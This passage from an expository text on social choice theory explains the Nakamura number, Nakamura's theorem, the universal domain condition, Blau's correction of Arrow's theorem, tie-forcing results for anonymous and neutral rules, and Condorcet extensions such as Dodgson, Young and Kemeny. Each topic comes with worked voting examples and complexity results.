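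Gale and Shapley also showed that a stable matching always exists if the people form two equal groups and each person can only pair with someone from the other group. For the roommates problem, according to *Random Stable Matchings*, Robert Irving's algorithm outputs either a stable matching or "No". The "No" has the same role as the empty set in the definition of a correspondence.

### Quotas and the core

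Making alternatives harder to defeat can avoid an empty result. Under a *q*-majority rule, x defeats y if at least *q* of the *n* voters rank x above y. The core is the set of alternatives that no other alternative defeats. Nurmi (2020) notes in *The Incidence of Some Voting Paradoxes Under Domain Restrictions* that when the quota is a simple majority and there is a Condorcet winner, the core contains only that winner. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, a quota of two produces a majority cycle, so the core is empty.

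A higher quota guarantees a non-empty core as long as there are not too many alternatives. The limit depends on how much the winning coalitions overlap, where a winning coalition is any group of at least *q* voters, enough to impose a defeat. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. In a five-person committee with a quota of three, any two winning coalitions share a member, but {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} have no member common to all three, so the number is 3.

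When a coalition needs at least *q* of the *n* voters to win, the Nakamura number is *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up to a whole number. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, credit this general formula to Ferejohn and Grether (1974) and Peleg (1978). The formula holds because a winning coalition leaves out at most *n* − *q* voters. Several winning coalitions have no common member exactly when each voter is left out of at least one of them, and this takes at least *n*/(*n* − *q*) coalitions. If *q* = *n*, no voter can be left out, so the Nakamura number is infinite.

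With 100 voters and a quota of 67, a winning coalition leaves out at most 33 voters. Three winning coalitions together leave out at most 99, so they always have a member in common. Four can leave out all 100, so the Nakamura number is 4.

### Nakamura's theorem

In 1979 Nakamura proved that, with a finite number of alternatives, the core is non-empty at every profile exactly when there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. The theorem also covers rules with other winning coalitions, such as rules that give some voters more votes than others. Kumabe and Mihara (2011) give a short proof in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*. For rankings, it runs as follows.

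Suppose first that there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number but the core is empty. Then for every alternative x, there is a winning coalition whose members all prefer some other alternative to x. Choose one such coalition for each alternative. There are fewer of these coalitions than the Nakamura number, so some voter belongs to all of them. This voter prefers another alternative to each one, which is impossible because a voter who ranks finitely many alternatives must have a favourite. So the core cannot be empty.

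Suppose there are at least *k* alternatives, where *k* is the Nakamura number. Choose *k* winning coalitions with no common member and arrange *k* of the alternatives in a circle. Assign each coalition a different alternative in the circle, which its members must rank below the next one around. No voter belongs to all *k* coalitions, so each voter can break the circle at the pair assigned to a coalition they are not in and rank the alternatives in a line that agrees with all the other pairs. Everyone ranks any remaining alternatives below these *k*. Every alternative is then defeated by another, so the core is empty.

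For 100 voters and a quota of 67, the theorem guarantees a non-empty core with up to three alternatives. Three alternatives can all lose only if they form a cycle. The three defeats in the cycle would need at least 3 × 67 = 201 supporting votes, but each voter can support at most two of them, so 100 voters can give at most 200.

The guarantee fails with four alternatives. Suppose 25 voters hold each of the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Everyone except the second group prefers a to b, so a defeats b by 75 votes to 25. Likewise, b defeats c, c defeats d, and d defeats a, each by 75 to 25. Each defeat exceeds the quota by eight votes, so the core is empty.

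| Quota out of 100 | Nakamura number | Largest safe number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 76 | 5 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | infinite | any finite number |

At a quota of 50, even two alternatives can defeat each other when half the voters prefer each one. At a quota of 100, one alternative defeats another only by unanimous vote, so the core contains exactly the alternatives that the Pareto correspondence selects. A voter with a veto, who belongs to every winning coalition, also makes the Nakamura number infinite, because no alternative can defeat that voter's favourite.

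The first half of the proof uses only the fact that each voter has a favourite. Kumabe and Mihara therefore extended the theorem to voters whose preferences contain cycles, provided that each voter has at least one alternative to which they prefer no other. The extended theorem guarantees a non-empty core even when a voter's preference has a cycle lower down, but not when a voter has no best alternative.

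### The price of a high quota

A higher quota prevents an empty core by leaving more pairs of alternatives undecided. Under simple majority with an odd number of voters, one alternative in each pair defeats the other, and the Nakamura number is 3 if there are at least three voters. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, showed that a rule for a finite electorate without veto players can have a Nakamura number above 3 only if it allows deadlocks, in which neither a group nor the rest of the voters form a winning coalition. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, a split of 60 to 40 is a deadlock.

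The core can therefore be large. Suppose 66 voters have the ranking abc and 34 have cba. No alternative gets 67 votes against another, so all three are in the core, including c, which almost two thirds of the voters rank last. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that 100 voters split at least 67 to 33 on a given pair is about 0.09%. The core is never empty, but it contains all three alternatives at more than 99% of profiles.

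Kumabe and Mihara (2011) proposed removing some of these winners by dropping any alternative for which the voters who prefer something else form a winning coalition, even if those voters disagree about what they prefer. For 100 voters with rankings and a quota of 67, this leaves the alternatives that at least 34 voters rank first. With three alternatives, at least one must survive, because if at most 33 voters ranked each one first, there would be at most 99 first places. They proved that the smaller set is non-empty at every profile under the same condition as the core, namely that there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. In the example with 66 and 34 voters, the method removes b and keeps a and c, so the group still has to choose between the favourite of 66 voters and the alternative those voters rank last. A group that wants narrower answers can keep simple majority and add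 a second rule for profiles that have no Condorcet winner.

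## What universal domain demands of a rule

A group that wants its rule to give an outcome at every profile has to impose universal domain. Let L be the set of all rankings of the alternatives and *n* the number of voters, so that Lⁿ is the set of all profiles. A correspondence F satisfies universal domain if F(P) is a non-empty set of alternatives for every P in Lⁿ. If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, the set R of all orderings with ties allowed replaces L, and F(P) must be non-empty for every P in Rⁿ.

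Le Breton and Weymark state the condition for social welfare functions as D = Rⁿ, or D = Lⁿ when individual preferences have no ties, where D is the function's domain. At each of these profiles the function must return an ordering, not just a non-empty set of winners. Arrow included this requirement in the definition of a social welfare function, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a separate condition, Social Ordering. Under the Encyclopedia's version, pairwise majority voting meets the domain condition because it yields a relation at every profile, but it violates Social Ordering when there is a majority cycle. Under Arrow's definition, it is not a social welfare function on the full set of profiles.

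Universal domain is a stronger requirement when preferences may include ties, because Rⁿ contains Lⁿ. So if no anonymous and neutral rule on Lⁿ always returns a single winner, none does on Rⁿ either.

### What the condition contains

Universal domain combines three demands, and a rule can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

Universal domain requires a rule to be defined whatever rankings the voters hold. A rule defined only for profiles that are single-peaked on the fixed line a–b–c does not meet this requirement, because it excludes any profile in which a voter holds acb or cab, the two rankings that put b last.

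Universal domain requires a rule to cover every combination of rankings that voters might hold. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 combinations. A rule defined only for profiles that are single-peaked on some line omits 48 of them, even if the line can vary from profile to profile and a voter can therefore hold any of the six rankings.

Universal domain requires a rule to select at least one alternative at every profile. Voters may report any rankings under the Condorcet rule, but when three voters strictly rank three alternatives, 12 of the 216 possible profiles have no Condorcet winner, so the rule selects nothing there.

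Universal domain does not require a rule to choose a single winner. A correspondence that returns all the alternatives at every profile satisfies the condition, although it is useless. With three voters and three alternatives, a correspondence can return any of seven non-empty sets at each of the 216 profiles, so 7²¹⁶ correspondences have universal domain. Unless it is combined with other axioms, the condition excludes very little that anyone would want.

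Universal domain requires a rule to cover every profile of preferences over a given set of alternatives. That set can have just two members, and the rule need not cover any smaller menu.

### From one free triple to every profile

Arrow's original 1951 theorem assumed less than universal domain. It required only one free triple, meaning three alternatives that every voter may rank in any order. The other conditions were independence, non-dictatorship, positive association and non-imposition. Positive association means that an alternative socially ranked above another stays above it if it rises in some voters' rankings and falls in none. Non-imposition means that voters' preferences can affect the social ranking of every pair.

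With exactly three alternatives, requiring one free triple is the same as requiring universal domain, so Arrow's 1951 theorem is correct. *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) recounts how Julian Blau discovered in 1957 that with more alternatives, one free triple is not enough for the theorem to hold.

Four alternatives are enough for a counterexample. Suppose three voters may rank a, b and c in any order, but each must put d either first or last. This leaves 12 of the 24 rankings, and {a, b, c} is a free triple. Let the social ordering rank a, b and c as voter 1 does. It puts d first if at least two voters do, and otherwise puts d last.

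This rule meets all of Arrow's 1951 conditions:

- It always produces an ordering, because d is never in the middle.
- It is independent. The social ranking of a and b depends only on how voter 1 ranks them, and the social ranking of a and d depends only on how the three voters rank a and d.
- No alternative loses a social victory by rising in someone's ranking, and the voters can reverse the social ranking of any pair.
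- Nobody is a dictator. The other two voters can outvote voter 1 on d, and voter 1 alone decides the order of a, b and c.

The rule also has the Pareto property, so it is a counterexample to a version of the theorem that says one free triple, the Pareto property, independence and non-dictatorship are incompatible. If voters may be indifferent among a, b and c, society can copy voter 1's ties, and the rest of the example stays the same.

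The usual proof of Arrow's theorem fails here at the step that extends a voter's power from one pair of alternatives to another. In the example, voter 1 prevails on a against b. To show that voter 1 also prevails on a against d, the proof uses a profile in which voter 1 ranks a above b above d, while everyone else ranks b above d above a. Society ranks a above b because voter 1 does, and b above d because everyone does, so it must rank a above d, even though only voter 1 does. But the example's domain excludes this profile because the other voters rank d between b and a, so the proof cannot use it to show that voter 1 is a dictator.

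Blau's remedy was to require every triple to be free. This condition is still much weaker than universal domain. For example, the six rankings dabc, adcb, bacd, bdca, cabd and cdba make every triple free, because deleting any one letter from all six leaves the other three in all six possible orders. Three voters can combine these rankings into 216 profiles, fewer than 2% of the 13,824 possible with four alternatives.

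Arrow's conclusion holds even on this small domain. By independence, the theorem for three alternatives applies to each triple separately, so each triple has a dictator. Any two of the four triples share a pair of alternatives. Two different voters cannot both dictate the ranking of a pair they may rank differently, so the same voter must be the dictator on all four triples.

Arrow adopted universal domain in the 1963 second edition of his book, where he also replaced positive association and non-imposition with the Pareto property. Cato (2013) notes in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* that Blau's objection also applied to a proof Ken-ichi Inada published in 1954. Arrow pointed out that one of the axioms in Blau's corrected version was redundant. Universal domain has remained the standard condition because it is simple to state, although theorists have known since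 Blau that the theorem holds under a weaker condition.

### Ties that no rule can avoid

Anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie at the majority cycle, so no resolute rule with universal domain for three voters and three alternatives can have both properties. The same conflict arises more simply when two voters disagree about two alternatives, because swapping the alternatives' names only swaps the voters' rankings. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) calls this conflict between anonymity, neutrality and resolvability the "ANR impossibility".

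Whether the conflict arises depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives. Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule with universal domain exists for *n* voters and *m* alternatives exactly when *m* cannot be written as a sum of divisors of *n* that are each greater than 1. A divisor may appear more than once, and a single divisor counts as a sum. Moulin set the result as a problem with hints, according to *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), which contains a proof.

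An example with six voters and five alternatives shows why such a sum rules out a resolute rule. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and 2 + 3 = 5. Suppose we rename a as b and b as a, and rename c as d, d as e and e as c. Repeating this renaming turns the ranking abcde into badec, abecd, bacde, abdec, baecd and then abcde again. Suppose each of the six voters holds a different one of these six rankings. The renaming then only changes which voter holds which ranking, so by anonymity and neutrality the set of winners must stay the same. Since every alternative changes its name, no single alternative can win, and the rule must return {a, b}, {c, d, e} or all five.

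For the converse, call a renaming of the alternatives a symmetry of a profile if each ranking has as many supporters after it as before. Let *s* be the number of symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. Any other renaming changes every ranking, so the symmetries group the rankings into families of *s* with equal support, and *s* therefore divides *n*. The symmetries also group the alternatives into classes whose members they exchange, and the size of each class divides *s* and hence *n*. If every class had at least two members, *m* would be a sum of divisors of *n* greater than 1. When *m* is not such a sum, some alternative therefore keeps its name under every symmetry. The rule can elect that alternative and make the corresponding choice at every profile that differs only in the names of the voters and alternatives.

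An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule may have to elect an alternative that every voter ranks last. Such a rule exists for two voters and three alternatives, because 3 is not a sum of divisors of 2 greater than 1. One example elects the alternative that holds the same place in both rankings, if there is exactly one, and otherwise the Borda winner. When the rankings are abc and bac, it elects c. Every anonymous, neutral and resolute rule must do the same, because exchanging a and b only swaps which voter holds which ranking.

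Adding the Pareto property makes the condition stricter. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) credits this version to Moulin as well: a resolute rule with all three properties exists exactly when *n* and *m*! have no common factor greater than 1, that is, when no prime *p* ≤ *m* divides *n*. If such a prime does divide *n*, the voters can all rank the same *p* alternatives on top, with equal numbers holding each of the *p* rotations of one order. The Pareto property excludes all other alternatives, and the rotation moves every one that remains. If no such prime divides *n*, no profile has a nontrivial symmetry, and the rule can choose freely among the alternatives that no other alternative unanimously beats.

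*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) attributes the common-factor condition to Moulin but omits the Pareto property. That property is necessary for the result, because with two voters and three alternatives an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists even though 2 and 3! = 6 share the factor 2.

The table shows which combinations allow an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule at every profile.

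| Voters | 2 alternatives | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | only without Pareto | none | only without Pareto |
| 3 | with Pareto | none | only without Pareto | only without Pareto |
| 4 | none | only without Pareto | none | only without Pareto |
| 5 | with Pareto | with Pareto | with Pareto | none |
| 6 | none | none | none | none |
| 7 | with Pareto | with Pareto | with Pareto | with Pareto |

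For five voters and three alternatives, one suitable rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the alternative that the fewest voters rank last. In a majority cycle every alternative beats another, so no alternative can be last for three of the five voters. The last places must therefore split 2, 2 and 1, so exactly one alternative has the fewest. The rule also has the Pareto property. Voters cannot unanimously prefer another alternative to a Condorcet winner. Nor can they unanimously prefer one alternative to another in a cycle, because the other two majorities share a voter, whose ranking would contradict that preference.

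Such cases are the exception. With three alternatives, only a third of possible voter counts are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and with ten alternatives the corresponding share drops to 23%. *Resolute refinements* also reports a 2015 finding by Campbell and Kelly that when there are more alternatives than voters, the anonymous, neutral and resolute rules that do exist have even worse flaws than violating Pareto.

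The exceptions disappear if voters may be indifferent. When every voter is indifferent among all the alternatives, renaming the alternatives leaves the profile unchanged, so neutrality forces a tie among all of them. The numbers of voters and alternatives therefore matter only when voters' preferences are strict.

### Spoilers and ties

Some ties are unavoidable, but a group might try to avoid the rest. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) showed that this attempt can conflict with how a rule treats new candidates, using axioms that compare the winners before and after a candidate joins.

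No anonymous and neutral rule that follows the majority on two alternatives can satisfy contraction consistency at every profile. Under this axiom, an alternative that wins from a menu must also win from any smaller menu that contains it. At the majority cycle, anonymity and neutrality require all three alternatives to win, so contraction consistency requires b to win from {a, b}. But two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a rule that follows the majority chooses only a.

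Binary expansion consistency requires that if x wins without y, and x is the only winner when the menu is {x, y}, then x must still be among the winners when y is added. This rules out spoilers. In Florida in 2000, polling suggests that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush head-to-head, and he would presumably have beaten Ralph Nader as well, but he lost under plurality voting with all three running.

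Many rules, including Split Cycle, satisfy this axiom along with anonymity and neutrality. Holliday and colleagues proved two theorems about adding limits on ties.

No correspondence that covers every profile with up to six alternatives satisfies anonymity, neutrality, binary expansion consistency, binary quasi-resoluteness and α-resoluteness together. Binary quasi-resoluteness requires a single winner whenever there are two alternatives and the voters do not split evenly. α-resoluteness requires that if x wins without y, and x is the only winner when the choice is between x and y, adding y does not increase the number of winners. For profiles with up to five alternatives, some correspondence satisfies all five axioms.

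The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. Quasi-resoluteness requires a single winner at every profile in which no pair ties and no two pairs have margins of the same size. No correspondence defined on every profile with up to four alternatives satisfies anonymity, neutrality, binary expansion consistency and quasi-resoluteness. With up to three alternatives, Split Cycle and several other rules satisfy all four conditions.

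The four-alternative theorem is striking because its condition on ties does not cover symmetrical profiles like the three-voter majority cycle. In a large election, the margins will almost always differ.

A hand proof of a slightly weaker result shows where the extra tie comes from. It also assumes that multiplying every group of voters by the same number, or removing one voter with each possible ranking, does not change the winners. Suppose 44 voters hold abc, 12 hold bca, 36 hold cab and 4 hold cba. Then a beats b by 64, b beats c by 16, and c beats a by 8. The three margins differ, so there is one winner. Suppose it is a.

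Halving the profile and renaming a as d, b as c, and c as a gives a copy in which d beats c by 32, c beats a by 8, a beats d by 4, and d must win. Adding eight voters with each of the six rankings brings the copy up to 96 voters without changing the margins or the winner. Since c beats a by 8 in both profiles, a single profile of 96 voters and four alternatives can contain both, and Holliday and colleagues constructed one in which d beats b and all six margins differ. In their profile, a wins among a, b and c and beats d, so a still wins when d joins. Similarly, d wins among a, c and d and beats b, so d still wins when b joins. The profile therefore has two winners, but quasi-resoluteness allows only one. If b or c wins the original profile instead, a copy eight times or a quarter of the size, respectively, leads to the same contradiction. This argument assumes that the majority's choice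 wins when there are two alternatives. If the minority's choice wins, reversing every ranking gives the proof.

Holliday and colleagues used a computer to remove the extra assumptions. Four alternatives form six pairs, and the margins in a profile are either all odd or all even, so six different margins require at least 11 voters. Eleven voters can form about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ profiles, far too many to check. Holliday and colleagues instead proved that if any rule satisfies the axioms, then so does one that uses only the margins. They then used a SAT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions are compatible, to show that no margin-based rule satisfies the axioms. They verified in Lean that they had translated the problem correctly.

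Restricting the domain does not easily remove this conflict. For rules that use only the margins, the solver found the conflict even on the domain of profiles whose margins all differ and lie between 2 and 12.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up neutrality. It can fix a list of the alternatives and elect the first one that no later alternative on the list beats by a majority. This rule covers every profile, is anonymous and resolute, and satisfies binary expansion consistency. If a new alternative y loses to the current winner x, then x still wins. When y is lower on the list, it cannot displace x because it does not beat x, and when y is higher, it is not elected because x beats it. Using one voter's ranking as the list gives a rule that is neutral but not anonymous. A group that wants to keep both properties has to choose between spoilers and additional ties. Beat Path, Minimax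 and Ranked Pairs, which are based on margins, return a single winner when all margins differ, but all three allow spoilers.

### What four familiar rules give up

Plurality and Borda produce a result at every profile, but they violate both independence and binary expansion consistency. In the vote on drinks, plurality puts milk above wine by four votes to three. If the two Germans move wine to the top, wine beats milk with five votes, although no voter has changed how they rank wine against milk. Plurality also allows spoilers, since beer beats either of the other drinks alone but milk wins when all three are available. The plurality ordering also violates the Pareto property, because if every voter ranks a above b above c, then b and c tie with no first places.

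Suppose three voters rank the alternatives abc and two rank them bca. Under the Borda rule, when only a and b are available, a wins by three votes to two, and a beats c by the same margin. When all three are available, b wins with 7 points to a's 6.

Two-thirds majority avoids these failures by declaring a tie when neither alternative reaches the quota. Suppose the quota is 67 of 100 voters, and 30 voters hold abc, 35 hold acb and 35 hold bac. Then a leads b by 65 to 35 and b leads c by 65 to 35, so both pairs tie, yet everyone prefers a to c. The ties are not transitive, so the result is not an ordering, even though it contains no cycle.

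In the table, the set of winners under each majority rule is the core. All four rules are anonymous and neutral, and none elects an alternative if there is another that every voter prefers to it. So with 100 voters, none of them can be resolute, meaning that it always elects a single winner.

| Rule (100 voters) | Ordering at every profile? | Ordering has Pareto property? | Independence? | Winner at every profile? | Binary expansion consistency? |
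|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Borda | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Two-thirds majority (quota 67) | no, ties are not transitive | yes, for the relation | yes | only with up to three alternatives | yes |
| Simple majority (quota 51) | no, majorities can cycle | yes, for the relation | yes | only with up to two alternatives | yes |

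## Extending a rule from its domain to every profile

A group that wants simple majority to decide can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and use some other method at the remaining profiles. A Condorcet extension is a correspondence, defined at every profile, that elects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Many rules are Condorcet extensions, and they can disagree even at a very small cycle.

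Suppose five voters choose among a, b and c. Two rank them abc, two bca and one cab. Three voters prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle, so the Condorcet rule selects no winner.

### Simple completions

The simplest extension is the Condorcet correspondence, which returns a, b and c here. With more alternatives, it can violate the Pareto property. If three voters have the rankings abcd, bcad and cabd, there is no Condorcet winner, so the rule selects all four alternatives, even though every voter ranks d last.

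Copeland's rule avoids this. It gives each alternative a score equal to the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it, and elects those with the highest score. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so it always has the highest score. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) compares the two rules on a cycle with a fourth alternative added, where Copeland's rule elects only the three alternatives in the cycle. In the five-voter profile, each alternative wins once and loses once, so all three score 0 and tie.

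Black's rule, named after the economist Duncan Black, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the five-voter profile, a has 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 = 5 points, b has 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 = 6 and c has 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, so Black's rule elects b. The voter with cab ranks b last and could make a the Condorcet winner by reporting abc instead.

Borda scores can also be used to eliminate alternatives. Baldwin's rule removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, recounts, and repeats until one is left. Here it removes c first, and a then beats b by three votes to two. Nanson's rule removes every alternative whose score is no higher than the average. The average here is 5, so it removes a and c, and b wins. Both rules are Condorcet extensions, because a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against each rival and so always scores above the average.

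Instant runoff repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes. It also removes c and elects a, but it is not a Condorcet extension, because it eliminates beer, the Condorcet winner, in the vote on drinks.

### The nearest profile with a clear winner

These completions use one method when there is a Condorcet winner and another when there is not, or rely on a score that happens to agree with the majority. A more systematic approach, distance rationalization, treats a profile without a clear winner as a distorted version of one that has a clear winner. It has two ingredients:

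- a consensus set, which contains profiles whose winner the group regards as beyond dispute;
- a distance, which measures how much one profile must change to become another.

An alternative wins at a profile if it is the clear winner of one of the nearest consensus profiles. If the nearest consensus profiles have different winners, those winners tie.

Each consensus profile is at distance zero from itself, so the rule returns its agreed winner unless a consensus profile with a different winner is also at distance zero. Without such a conflict, the rule extends the original partial rule to every profile at a finite distance from some consensus profile.

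The table gives some results collected in *Distance rationalization of social rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016). The swap distance between two profiles is the minimum number of swaps of adjacent alternatives in voters' rankings needed to turn one profile into the other. For a single voter, this equals the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently.

| Consensus set | Fewest swaps | Fewest voters given a new ranking | Fewest voters removed |
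|---|---|---|---|
| All voters have the same ranking | Kemeny | most common ranking | most common ranking |
| All voters have the same favourite | Borda | plurality | plurality |
| There is a Condorcet winner | Dodgson | voter replacement | Young |

The rows differ in which profiles are taken to have an undisputed winner. A profile in which everyone has the same favourite always has a Condorcet winner, but a profile can have a Condorcet winner without everyone sharing a favourite. This is why Borda and plurality can be completions of the partial rule that selects a unanimous favourite without being Condorcet extensions.

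### Dodgson and Young

In 1876, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed the rule that elects the alternative needing the fewest swaps to become the Condorcet winner.

In the five-voter profile, a beats b but loses to c by two votes to three. If one voter changes bca to bac, a beats c too, so a needs one swap. Alternative b beats c but loses to a by two votes to three, and it also needs one swap, from abc to bac. Alternative c beats a but has only one vote against b. It needs two more votes, which it gets if, for example, one voter changes abc to acb and another changes bca to cba. The scores of a, b and c are 1, 1 and 2, so Dodgson's rule returns a and b.

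H. Peyton Young suggested in 1977 looking for the largest group of voters that has a Condorcet winner. Two voters prefer a to c and three prefer c to a, so removing one of the three only produces a tie. Removing both voters with bca leaves abc, abc and cab, and a then beats b by three to nothing and c by two to one. Removing both voters with abc instead makes b the Condorcet winner. Only one voter prefers c to b, so c becomes the Condorcet winner only after removing the other four. The smallest number of removals is 2 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, so Young's rule also returns a and b.

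Some authors require only a weak Condorcet winner. The scores are then 1, 1 and 3, and the winners are the same.

Adding voters instead of removing them gives the Minimax rule, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is best. In their worst pairwise contests, a and b each get two votes and c gets one, so a and b tie again. Either would become the Condorcet winner if two new voters ranked it first, while c would need four such voters.

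Replacing a voter's ranking can elect a different alternative from removing the voter, as Young's rule does. Meskanen and Nurmi claimed in 2008 that replacement leads to Young's rule, but Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) refuted this in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* with an example of 29 voters and four alternatives. In it, a loses to each of b, c and d by 13 votes to 16, and most of a's opponents rank two of these three above a and the third below. Removing such a voter helps a against two rivals but hurts it against the third, so a needs 12 removals while b needs only 8. A replacement ballot can put a above all three, so a needs 3 replacements while b needs 4. Voter replacement therefore elects a, but Young's rule does not.

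### Kemeny, Borda and plurality

John Kemeny's 1959 rule selects the rankings with the fewest disagreements with the voters, summed over all voters and all pairs of alternatives. Giving every voter the same one of these rankings produces a unanimous profile as close as possible to the original. As a correspondence, the rule elects the top alternative of each such ranking.

Among the five voters, the ranking abc disagrees with two about a and b, one about b and c, and three about a and c, for a total of six disagreements. The totals for the other rankings are computed in the same way.

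| Ranking | Disagreements on a, b | On b, c | On a, c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| acb | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| bac | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| bca | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| cab | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| cba | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The rankings abc and bca tie with six, so Kemeny's rule returns a and b.

The Borda rule uses the same distance but requires only that all voters rank the same alternative first. Moving an alternative to the top of a ranking takes one swap for each alternative above it, and each swap adds one point to its Borda score. With five voters and three alternatives, an alternative that everyone ranks first has 10 points, so the number of swaps needed is 10 minus the Borda score. This gives 5 swaps for a, 4 for b and 6 for c, so b is the only winner.

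Plurality also selects the alternatives closest to being a common favourite, but it measures distance by the number of voters whose rankings must change, however large each change is. Alternatives a and b are each ranked first by two voters, so making either one the common favourite requires changing three rankings. Making c the common favourite requires changing four, so a and b tie.

The choice of distance can also reflect an assumption about why voters disagree. Suppose there is a correct ranking, all rankings are equally likely to be the correct one, and each voter judges each pair independently, with the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right. Each time a voter disagrees with a candidate ranking on a pair, that ranking becomes less probable by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*). The most probable ranking is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's. If *p* = 0.6, abc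 and bca are equally probable in the example, and each is 1.5 times as probable as bac, which has one more disagreement. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, under a different model of voters' errors, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be truly best.

### Agreement leaves the rest open

Eight Condorcet extensions return four different sets of winners at the five-voter cycle. Dodgson, Young, Kemeny and Minimax return a and b, Baldwin returns a, Black and Nanson return b, and Copeland returns all three. They all agree at every profile that has a Condorcet winner.

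With three alternatives, anonymity and neutrality leave only one extension for three voters but 49 for five. Up to renaming voters and alternatives, the 540 five-voter profiles without a Condorcet winner are of two kinds. Of these, 180 are versions of the five-voter example, and the other 360 are versions of abc, bca, bca, cab, acb, where each majority is three to two. In both kinds, any renaming of the alternatives changes the number of voters with each ranking. An anonymous and neutral rule may therefore choose any of the seven non-empty sets of alternatives at one profile of each kind, which determines its choices at the others and gives 7 × 7 = 49 extensions.

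Requiring a rule to be distance rationalizable does not narrow the choice either, unless the distance must be a natural one. Hadjibeyli and Wilson proved that any rule that extends the Condorcet rule to every profile is the nearest-consensus rule for some distance. The same holds for other consensus sets in which every alternative is the clear winner in at least one profile. Their proof builds the distance from the rule. Two different profiles are at distance 1 if one has a single winner who also wins at the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. If the rule elects a and b at a profile, the consensus profiles won by a or b are at distance 1 and those won by c are at distance 2, so the nearest-consensus rule also elects a and b.

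The method works even for a perverse rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the alternative with the lowest Borda score. This rule elects c in the five-voter profile, and some distance justifies that result. The method is informative only when the consensus set and the distance have some independent appeal, as distances that count swaps or removals do.

A rule extended using a natural distance can still elect a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other in pairwise votes. No Condorcet extension can do this when there is a Condorcet winner, but Nurmi notes that Dodgson's rule and Minimax can at other profiles, and can even elect a Condorcet loser that more than half the voters rank last.

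An example with 39 voters shows this. Let six voters hold each of dabc, dbca and dcab, and seven hold each of abcd, bcad and cabd. Then d loses to each of the others by 18 votes to 21, and 21 voters rank it last. Among the other three, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 26 to 13. To become the Condorcet winner, d needs two more votes against each of its three rivals, which takes six swaps. Alternative a needs seven more votes against c, which takes seven swaps, and by symmetry b and c also need seven each. Dodgson's rule therefore elects d. Minimax does too, because d's worst result is 18 votes and the others' is 13.

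Young's rule elects d here as well, although Nurmi lists it among the rules that never elect a Condorcet loser. Removing four of the voters who rank d last leaves d ahead of each rival by 18 to 17, while each of the other candidates needs 14 removals to get ahead of all its rivals. Kemeny's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, because moving one from the top of a ranking to the bottom always reduces the number of disagreements.

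### The cost of finding the winner

Finding a Condorcet winner takes little computation, because it only requires counting the votes for each pair of alternatives. Some extensions, including Copeland, Black and Minimax, are also quick to compute at every profile. Dodgson, Young and Kemeny define the winner by a search over possible changes, which can be very large. With 20 alternatives, Kemeny's rule compares more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings.

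Some methods can avoid checking every ranking, but probably not in every case. Finding a Kemeny or Dodgson winner is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because majority cycles can overlap. A ranking's score is the sum of the margins of the majorities it overrules, and the best ranking has the lowest score. The five-voter profile has one cycle, with margins of 1, 3 and 1, and overruling either majority with margin 1 gives a best ranking, abc or bca. With many alternatives, overruling one majority can break several cycles at once, and finding the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that breaks them all is a well-known NP-hard problem in graph theory.

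Computing a Kemeny ranking is hard even with as few as three voters. With two voters, each voter's own ranking is optimal. The complexity for three voters was open for 25 years, until Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved that the problem is NP-hard. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found the proof that Peters then simplified. Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so the result extends to every larger odd number of voters. Earlier work had covered the even numbers from four up.

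Madarasi showed that for any fixed number of voters of at least three, the problem becomes easy if every pairwise majority includes more than two thirds of the voters. As with the quota of 67 out of 100, three such majorities cannot form a cycle, so the majority relation is the Kemeny ranking. If the required majority is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard.

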